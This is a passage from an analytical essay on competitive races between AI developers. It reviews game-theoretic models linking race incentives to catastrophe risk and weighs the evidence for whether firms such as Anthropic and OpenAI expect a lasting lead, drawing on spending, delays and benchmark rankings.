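|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V = B$ | 25% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| $V = 3B$ | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 75.0% |
| $V = 9B$ | 75% | 12.0% | 95% | 81.4% |

The first tripling of the prize raises the probability of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 6 more, because the laboratories run out of chips to move into capability research. Safety research is fixed at 5 percent of their chips, so capability research can use at most 95 percent, which leaves none for serving customers. Once the laboratories reach that limit, a larger prize cannot make them go faster.

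Near the baseline, small changes in the prize have large effects on research. By Gan's formula, a prize about a fifth larger would raise the research share from 50 to 75 percent, and one about a third smaller would lower it to 25 percent. The probability of catastrophe changes less, to 79 percent with the larger prize and 66 percent with the smaller one.

Gan assumes that the prize exists. A laboratory that believes it exists with probability $q$ would replace $V$ with $qV$, so a laboratory that thinks a prize of $3B$ has a one-in-three chance of existing would behave as in the first row of the table. Halving $\kappa$ has the same effect as halving the prize's share. Similarly, effort in the hybrid payoff depends on $d$ and $qV$ only through their product, $d\,qV$.

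In the hybrid payoff model, doubling every reward doubles spending, because effort costs money. In Gan's model, however, laboratories go faster by risking everything they have, including the prize itself. If the prize and the flat stake both double, a laboratory has twice as much to win and twice as much to lose, so its pace stays the same. An AI industry with far more money in it would therefore race no harder in Gan's model unless the prize had grown faster than what the losers keep.

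### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent. Gan divides this increase between the contest and the hazard externality, and their shares depend on which he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the probability falls to 12 percent, so the contest accounts for 91 percent of the increase. If he removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the increase. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

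The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance of the prize. Removing either cause alone lowers the research share from 50 percent to about 3 percent or less.

The contest accounts for less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation for a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed:

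| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

These percentages depend heavily on how Gan arrived at $\kappa$. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research and chose the $\kappa$ that makes this their best choice, rather than measuring how much a head start is worth. He therefore attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. At a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, much less is left to explain, and the fitted $\kappa$ is so small that a year's head start would improve a laboratory's odds against a rival by only about 12 percent.

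If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push the laboratories past 50 percent, so the contest isn't needed to explain their speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though he expects the figure to be higher for a takeoff as fast as the one in his model. A laboratory may therefore be going fast because it sees a great prize or because it sees little danger, and its speed alone doesn't show which. In the model, the prize is the main reason for speed only if the laboratories accept the high estimates of risk.

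The other inputs are also illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on judgement. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ fixed and sets the takeoff at 9 months at full speed, the laboratories race at the 95 percent limit and the probability of catastrophe is 77 percent. With a takeoff of 36 months, they put 33 percent into research and the probability is 66 percent. The contest's average share of the gap is 65 or 66 percent in every case.

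### What a flat stake leaves out

A laboratory can lose the flat stake $B$ but can't increase it by racing, as it can with revenue from customers. If half of the flat stake were instead contested revenue that depended on arrival dates as strongly as the prize does, the contested part of the industry's stake would rise from 50 to 75 percent. This would have the same effect as a prize nine times the flat stake, and the laboratories would race at the limit.

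Revenue probably depends less on a head start than a decisive advantage does, but even a weak dependence matters at this point in the model. Under an extension of Gan's formula, the research share would rise from 50 to 75 percent if a laboratory that arrived a year early got just 18 percent more of this revenue than a rival. Given his other inputs, Gan's calculation therefore probably understates how fast competing laboratories would go.

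The laboratories also cannot choose how much safety research to do. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25 percent on all of them, they put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower it to 4 percent. The laboratories also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the probability from 75 to 63 percent if their pace stayed the same, but because they go faster, it falls only to 66 percent.

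### Speed bought with safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm chooses how to divide its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan rules out this choice. In the 2026 paper, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

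Competition can lead firms to race for AGI even when achieving it has a negative expected value. This happens when the market is above a critical size; below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it without causing a catastrophe and nothing to the others, that every firm loses 60 in a catastrophe, and that the firm that builds it has a 70 percent chance of causing one. The winner expects 30 from success and −42 from catastrophe, or −12 in total. A firm that lets a rival win expects −42. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if one of them is going to, each would rather be the one. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this can explain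 why firms call for regulation of the whole industry while they invest billions in going faster.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can invest in both safety and speed. In a crowded market they make it more dangerous, possibly because firms there care mostly about not losing to someone else, while a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect.

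Gan also finds that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. Each laboratory in his model has its own chips, so an additional laboratory doesn't leave the others with fewer. With the baseline prize, two laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into research, three put in 50 percent and four put in 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. These figures assume that each laboratory's contribution to the hazard shrinks as others join. If each new laboratory instead adds its full hazard, the incentive to race peaks at three laboratories and then weakens slightly, but the total risk keeps rising up to five laboratories, the most that Gan examined.

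In Polborn's model, where the riskiest player alone determined the danger, more rivals made each player more careful. Which result applies to AI depends on whether several laboratories at the same level are more dangerous than one. They probably are if the main threat is that any of them might lose control of its own system.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a pace once and never react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm is advancing. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has, but its profit shrinks if the other continues.

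If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite point. At first, taking one more step while its rival stands still raises a firm's profit enough to justify the danger. As the technology becomes more hazardous, the extra profit eventually no longer justifies the danger, and no equilibrium goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it, face the same calculation and stop too. The firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

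This model has no prize for a single winner. In one of its examples, a firm's potential revenue grows with its own technology, and the share it receives depends on how far ahead it is. The firms then stop when the hazard reaches $\beta + \gamma/2$, where $\beta$ is the growth in potential revenue from one unit of progress and $\gamma$ is how sensitive the shares are to a lead. In their illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set $\beta$ at 0.3 and use a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The last column below follows from these values if both firms go to the limit.

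| Sensitivity $\gamma$ | Share of a firm one unit ahead | Hazard at which the firms stop | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.55 | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.80 | 78% |

Competition for revenue is therefore enough to make a race very dangerous, even when neither firm ever expects to drive the other out of the market. The firms stop where a monopolist would if a lead brings no extra customers, but they can go on until the hazard is almost three times as high if a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent of the market.

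The restraint in this model depends on each firm noticing quickly that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, a firm that stops falls behind and remains in danger while its rival continues, so it does better to keep going. There is then an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, and profits late in the race meet a certain condition, both eventually stop. But each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

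Doubts about the rival have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees some probability that its rival is a type that never stops. If that probability is high, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. If it is low, firms that are both willing to stop will almost always do so. Faster detection can make matters worse when the probability is moderate, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out.

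### Keeping pace with safety research

A firm might be more willing to pause if it could start again later than if it had to stop for good. In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, the hazard grows the further ahead the firm gets.

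Suppose, with invented numbers, that both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race, and that safety advances at half the speed at which the firms race. If both slow down to match safety, they run no risk and their profits grow by 10 percent a year. Racing is then worth more to them only if its hazard, suitably averaged over the years ahead, is below 10 percent a year.

Whether they keep pace depends on what each expects. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of technology and safety. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms may race even though each would be better off if they paced. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium. A firm that is ahead then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, because going further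 alone would endanger profits it already has.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as a firm at full speed, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of hazard. Secrecy makes firms more tempted to break the pace, because a firm that hides new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure could make a race more dangerous by revealing that it was close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disclosure helps because firms that see a rival speed up can respond by racing, and that threat discourages the rival from speeding up.

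### Releasing first to keep customers

A firm must also decide when to release a system it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release now or test for one period first. If only one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other releases its own. One possible reason is that it can use data from its customers to improve the system.

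Take an invented case in which the whole market is worth 10 billion dollars a period, an unsafe release costs 12 billion in liability and there is an even chance that the technology is unsafe. The two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and a period of testing would settle the question. An early release loses 1 billion on average, so the firms would earn most between them if both waited. If the first to release keeps 80 percent of the market, a firm's expected earnings over the two periods, in billions of dollars, are:

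| Own choice | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Release early | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2.0 instead of 2.5. The outcome depends on the share that the first firm keeps. Above 70 percent, both release early. Between 60 and 70 percent, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of premature release to FOMO, the fear of missing out. Below 60 percent, a firm prefers to wait even if its rival releases early.

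Two firms are more likely to race to release when their technologies are alike. A head start is valuable only if the firm will face a rival later. When the technologies are alike, a firm with a safe product can expect a rival, because its competitor's product is likely to be safe too.

Competition can also delay release. If testing is unreliable, both firms learn things from an early release that they could not learn in the laboratory, and each would prefer the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues find cases in which only one firm or neither releases early, although together they would earn more if both did. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to free-riding in this way, and finally to both waiting, as they would if they cooperated.

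A level of early release that is too low for the firms may still be enough for the public, because liability covers only part of the harm that an unsafe system may do. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, welfare is highest if neither firm releases in the first period, provided that results in the second period don't count for much more than those in the first. In that case, the public would benefit from the delay that free-riding causes.

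### Whether greater danger slows the race

In most of these models, a firm becomes more cautious as the technology becomes more dangerous. If the hazard in Gan's model were two thirds higher at every stage, full speed would carry a 90 percent probability of catastrophe, and the laboratories would cut their research share from 50 percent to between 8 and 25 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, racing is no longer an equilibrium once the hazard is high enough.

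*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. Its two players suffer equally from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the damage appears in the payoffs from both waiting and deploying and cancels out when a player compares them. The same happens in the numerical example for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If a catastrophe did 600 in damage to each firm instead of 60, winning would be worth −390 and losing −420, and the difference would still be 30. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone and only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

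The cost cancels in this way only if a player's restraint has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. This fairly describes a firm whose rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. But in Gan's model, each laboratory adds to the hazard, so one that slows down makes itself somewhat safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can end the danger by leading its rival to stop, and in Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits bears none of the liability for its rival's failure.

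The models also differ on whether rivals follow a cautious firm. UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's baseline, where the prize is exactly three times the flat stake, rivals hardly react to a small slowdown. With three laboratories, they slow down in response if the prize is larger than that and speed up if it is smaller.

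The payoff from second place matters as well. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the player who deploys second gets almost nothing, so a player who waits and comes second has almost nothing to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are behind still have earnings, which they would lose in a catastrophe. The runners-up in today's AI market earn billions, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better. But a firm's caution depends on what it expects second place to be worth later, and a firm that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage may expect it to be worth nothing.

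## What AI developers say and do about a lasting lead

Outsiders must infer what a developer believes about $q$ and $V$ from what its leaders tell investors and governments, and from how the company spends its money and time.

Anthropic made an unusually direct claim about a lasting lead in early 2023, when it was looking for investors. AIwire (2023), citing documents that TechCrunch had obtained, quotes the company's pitch deck as saying that the firms that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". "Anyone" could include OpenAI or mean only newcomers starting from nothing. A company raising money also has a strong incentive to describe its market as one that will soon close.

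Anthropic sought 300 million dollars at a valuation of 4.1 billion, which was modest beside this prediction. If the prize were worth 1 trillion dollars and the company had no other value, a 0.4 percent chance of winning it would justify that valuation. Investors who wanted ten times their money back would have had to put the chance at about 4 percent.

### Claims about firms and claims about countries

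In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote again about a lasting lead, this time one held by a country. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems. He said it was unclear whether the American lead would last. But he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI.

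The same mechanism could make a single firm's lead permanent. But Amodei wrote that multiple American companies would definitely have enough chips, so several firms would share the lead he had in mind. The passage therefore contains no estimate of $q$ for Anthropic. He was also arguing for export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Amodei's essay offers evidence both for and against a lasting lead by one firm. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had essentially replicated a model that OpenAI had previewed only about four months earlier, and Amodei expected both American and Chinese laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency gains. Both points suggest that leads erode. But he also thought several companies could make good reasoning models only temporarily, because costs would soon rise. That could leave fewer competitors, though the lead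 could still keep passing from one to another.

Amodei's later remarks are more about how intense the race is than how it will end. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood, he expected the commercial race to "only continue to heat up" and saw legislation as the only solution. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. No lead in this race has been decisive so far. But he also thought that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, which is the usual reason for expecting the next lead to be decisive.

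Politicians' remarks are even less useful for estimating what firms believe. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026. He was speaking about the United States and China. A firm might agree with him and still expect to share the American market with two or three others for decades.

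### Markets worth trillions

Companies preparing to sell shares have published very large estimates of their potential markets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, estimates its own at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it in applications for businesses, according to Graylin (2026) in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*. Since the global market for information technology and software is only $5 to $6 trillion, Graylin infers that SpaceX is counting on spending on AI to replace office workers' wages.

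A total addressable market is what all sellers together could earn if everyone who might use the product bought it, so it is an estimate of how large the revenue pool $R$ could become. It is an estimate of the prize $V$ only if one seller takes the whole market. A company can sincerely expect a 30-trillion-dollar market while believing that a decisive advantage is impossible.

Graylin reports that many heads of AI laboratories and their investors expect one firm, the first to reach AGI, to capture roughly the value of white-collar work, about 9 trillion dollars a year in the United States and 30 trillion worldwide. He says most of them talk about this only in private, so readers have to rely on his word and his reading of the SpaceX filing. He considers the windfall a mirage, and he may overstate how common the belief is because he is arguing against it.

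If a firm does hold this belief, a tiny probability $q$ is enough to change its behaviour. If the prize is 30 trillion dollars and decisiveness is 1, a probability of 0.35 percent makes the prize count for as much as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which You and Bye put at 105 billion dollars in August 2026. Few chief executives could say whether they believed the probability was 0.1 percent or 1 percent, but with these numbers two equal firms would each spend 34 billion dollars at the lower probability and 101 billion at the higher one.

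Graylin also cites an April 2026 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, whose participants included professionals at the leading laboratories. Their median forecast was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5 percent a year until 2030, much like everyone else's. He concludes that either the staff are wrong or their bosses are telling investors something different from what the staff believe. But a median forecast is a poor guide to beliefs about unlikely events, because a researcher who sees a five percent chance that one firm takes everything can give the same median as one who sees no chance.

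### Commitments to buy chips

Amodei once called his rivals' data-centre announcements "kind of frothy" and told Fortune that a business should generate cash rather than burn it. By the time it listed on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic had itself committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie.

Whether this shows belief in a prize depends heavily on the revenue figure used for comparison. The 417 billion in commitments equals 46 years of sales at Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026, but little more than six years at the revenue reported for the end of July. In January, only an enormous prize might have seemed to justify such sums, but by the summer, continued growth in ordinary sales could justify much of them. The total also overstates the effort to win a prize, since a good part of the equipment will presumably serve customers'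 requests.

Planned losses are similarly ambiguous. Projections cited by Fortune had Anthropic breaking even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Anthropic did better and, as Karpf notes, had two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026. A firm that plans to lose money until 2030 must expect large income afterwards, but that income could come from a permanent lead or from a bigger market that several firms share.

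Firms may also want to spend more than they can raise. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that when training becomes cheaper, companies put the whole saving into smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". In that case, a firm's spending measures how much money it can raise. If three firms each spend 60 billion dollars because nobody will finance more, the effort formula gives only a minimum of 270 billion dollars for $R + d\,qV$.

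### What Anthropic gave up by waiting

Delays are more direct evidence, because a firm that waits gives up time it could have used to get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower progress, arguing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He added that a coordinated slowdown would allow this "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

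Anthropic then took some steps alone. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using any such model to improve future ones. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), adds that smaller research projects continued, while dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than a hundred others were to follow.

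Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the cost. With three equally advanced laboratories and his baseline contest, falling six weeks behind lowers a firm's chance of winning the prize by about 2.3 percentage points. This costs the firm $4 billion if the expected prize is $180 billion, as in the earlier example, or $41 billion if it is ten times as large. But if the first to finish were certain to win, the firm would lose its entire third of the expected prize, or $60 billion in the smaller case. The delay is therefore hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few weeks will decide a race between equally advanced firms.

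According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay is easier to explain if Anthropic thought it had time to spare, since a leader can give up part of such a lead and still be in front.

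The purpose of the delay also makes it harder to interpret. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment, but also to protect the new model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole them would have the lead without having paid for it. A firm that placed an enormous value on a permanent lead would have good reason to spend six weeks making the weights harder to steal.

The 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research ten percent faster, the laboratory loses about a day and a half. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He makes what he calls an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous levels.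 The waits would then add up to twelve weeks.

Amodei wants legislation to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. He describes the shorter wait as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so some of the difference may be caution about an untried rule. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect from a firm that cares about its position relative to rivals, because a common rule does not change that position. This matters equally to a firm worried about next year's customers and to one worried about permanent defeat.

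Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how much it gave up. Tech Trenches points out that only the company knew the original date and decides when its safety work is good enough. There probably was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept selling its existing products and released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

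In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this only in part. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has had little choice.

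The share price is weak independent evidence of how much a six-week lead is worth. If investors thought it was worth a few percent of the company, the shares should have dropped when Amodei announced the delay. Instead, they rose by about 8 percent in early trading. But investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus a month before, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several global indexes.

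### How rivals responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in September that the industry should pace frontier development, and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic had offered. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. It is hard to tell from these statements how much they value a month's lead. A firm can admit evaluators without slowing its research, and it can praise a collective slowdown while expecting it never to happen.

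Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A firm that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one, so a firm that cares mostly about a permanent lead should prefer this kind of restraint. Postponing training lets a firm keep selling its existing models while it falls behind in research, which should suit a firm that cares mostly about this year's customers.

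By this measure, Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is mixed. It delayed training and kept selling its existing products, as a firm focused on revenue would, but it also held back the general release of new models. It said it did so because it needed to get better at detecting misuse, a concern that a firm with no interest in a permanent lead could also have.

Google continued to release models, putting out four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases show that Google didn't hold these models back. But the models may have been ready long before Amodei's first essay, so their release dates are weak evidence of how fast Google was training their successors.

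### Four explanations for the same spending

Even an outsider who knew exactly how much each firm spent to get ahead could not tell how large a prize the firms expected, because $R$ and $d\,qV$ enter the effort formula for equal firms only as a sum. If each of three firms spends 60 billion dollars, that sum is 270 billion. The revenue pool could be 90 billion and the expected prize 180 billion, as in the earlier example, or the firms could expect no prize and a market that grows to 270 billion.

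When AI threatens a firm's older business, the firm competes harder, just as it would in a growing market. Within ten years, for example, Google's advertising income might depend on whose model is best. If 180 billion dollars of the three firms' older sales depended on the quality of their AI, they would compete for those sales too, and effort would rise to 60 billion dollars even if no firm believed in a prize.

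Cheap capital adds another possibility. Let $c$ be what a dollar of spending costs a firm's present owners. The formula then becomes

$$x^* = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{R + d\,qV}{c}$$

If enthusiastic new investors overpay for shares, $c$ falls below one. If $c$ is 33 cents, firms competing only for 90 billion in revenue would also spend 60 billion each. That case is extreme, but a smaller discount combined with some growth would produce the same spending.

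The table compares the four explanations for three firms and a decisiveness of 1. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The last two columns show how effort would change after two kinds of news.

| Explanation | What the firms compete for | Effort of each firm | Effort if expected AI revenue falls 10% | Effort if capital stops being cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | AI revenue 90, expected prize 180 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
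| Growing market | AI revenue 270 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Threatened older business | AI revenue 90, older sales 180 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Cheap capital | AI revenue 90 | 60 | 54 | 20 |

Speed is no easier to interpret than money. In Gan's model, a laboratory's pace depends on how decisive a month of head start is, $\kappa$, and on the prize's share of everything at stake, $\varphi$. An observed pace reveals only their product:

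$$\kappa\varphi = \frac{M - n\rho}{n-1}$$

Here $M$ is the value of a month at that pace and $\rho$ is the discount rate. With Gan's baseline numbers, the product is about 3.75 percent a month. Under each combination below, three laboratories put half their computing power into research.

| Prize | Prize's share of the stake $\varphi$ | Decisiveness of a month $\kappa$ | Chance of the prize for a laboratory one year ahead |
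|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to one laboratory's flat stake | 25% | 0.15 | 75% |
| Three times the flat stake | 50% | 0.075 | 55% |
| Nine times the flat stake | 75% | 0.05 | 48% |

The belief $q$ is even harder to isolate, because the prize in the first column would really be $qV$. The estimate of the product also depends on how dangerous the laboratories think AI is. If Gan had assumed that the laboratories put 75 percent of their computing power into research instead of 25 percent, the product would be only about a third larger. But if the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the product would be roughly an eighth as large.

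### Observations that would separate the explanations

One sign that developers are competing for a lasting lead would be spending that does not follow expected revenue. In the first table, a ten percent fall in expected AI revenue lowers effort by ten percent if customers are the only reward, but by only about three percent if two thirds of the stake is a prize. A fall in revenue would be a poor test if it happened because models had stopped improving, since firms would probably also lose faith in the prize. A price war would be a better test, because it lowers what every firm earns from customers without making a decisive lead less likely.

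A firm with a threatened older business would react less to a price war, as would a firm pursuing a winner-take-all prize, so comparing firms with and without such a business helps separate the two motives. Anthropic has no advertising or office software business to defend, yet its commitments are more than six times its annualised revenue. Fear for an existing business therefore cannot explain those commitments, though it may well explain part of what Google or Microsoft spends.

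Tighter financing would help show why a firm spends so much on research. If the firm cut its research to what its sales could support, cheap capital had probably explained much of its earlier spending. Selling assets or taking on expensive debt to keep the research going would be better evidence that the firm was competing for something besides present revenue.

The most direct evidence that AI developers believe in a lasting lead might be how much they pay for speed. Suppose a developer pays an extra 2 billion dollars to get a data centre three months early, and expects a profit of 1 billion from serving customers during those months. It must then value the head start at another 1 billion at least. Some of that value could come from customers it hopes to keep afterwards, so one contract would prove little. But if firms paid much more for early delivery of research chips than of chips that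 serve customers, and kept doing so when customers switched freely between models, the most likely explanation would be that they believe in a lasting lead.

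## Whether a lead in AI lasts

A developer that makes sacrifices for speed in the hope of a lasting lead may be wrong to think one is possible. So far, no lead has lasted. Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index, has identified the leading model at each point since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

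### Models change places faster than firms

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the leading model had changed 17 times, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from June to November 2025, lost first place to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days, and then led with a series of models until at least June 2026. Each of these three OpenAI leads lasted more than five months.

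Rivals still caught up within a few months. Epoch's scores and release dates give the following times for another firm to match three of OpenAI's leading models:

| OpenAI model | Score | Release | First rival to match it | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

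These times show no trend, though three cases are too few to establish one. First place can also depend on tiny differences. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch's index. Epoch recalculates the index from time to time, and its table now shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, a gap far smaller than the margin of error.

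The race was just as close in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 on Epoch's index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic had just overtaken Google on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

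### Revenue that buys more computing power

A firm with higher sales can buy more chips, train a better model and sell still more, but its percentage lead may not grow. In the hybrid payoff, revenue is proportional to effort, so if two firms spend all their revenue on the next model, a 20 percent lead stays at 20 percent. The lead grows only if customers' spending rises more than proportionately with effort, and it shrinks if investors give extra money to the firm behind.

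Anthropic, initially the smaller firm, has gained on OpenAI rather than falling further behind. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts growth in 2025 at around 200 to 300 percent for OpenAI and 800 percent for Anthropic. According to You and Bye's figures, Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined annualised revenue rose from 30 percent at the start of 2026 to 62 percent by August. That share may since have fallen. In late November Parekh put Anthropic at 81 billion dollars and OpenAI at roughly 70 billion, which gives Anthropic 54 percent. The firms count some sales differently, so the changes in these shares are more reliable than their levels.

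Investors also continue to back both firms. Parekh values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion, and puts commitments to buy computing power at about $750 billion for OpenAI and $895 billion for Anthropic. If Anthropic used its entire advantage of about 19 percent for training, and computing power doubled every six months as in Gan's model, it would be about a month and a half ahead. At that rate, a firm would need twice its rival's computing power to be six months ahead.

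### Customers who can leave

A firm could lose its technical lead and still keep its customers if switching were expensive, but recent prices suggest that it isn't. In November Anthropic charged 8 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and 40 dollars per million of output for its new top model, down from 10 and 50 dollars for the previous one. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was set to cost half as much. Falling costs may explain part of the cut, but a firm whose customers could not leave would have less reason to pass the savings on. Google also sells Anthropic's Claude through its cloud service, so customers there can switch between the two firms' models without changing cloud provider.

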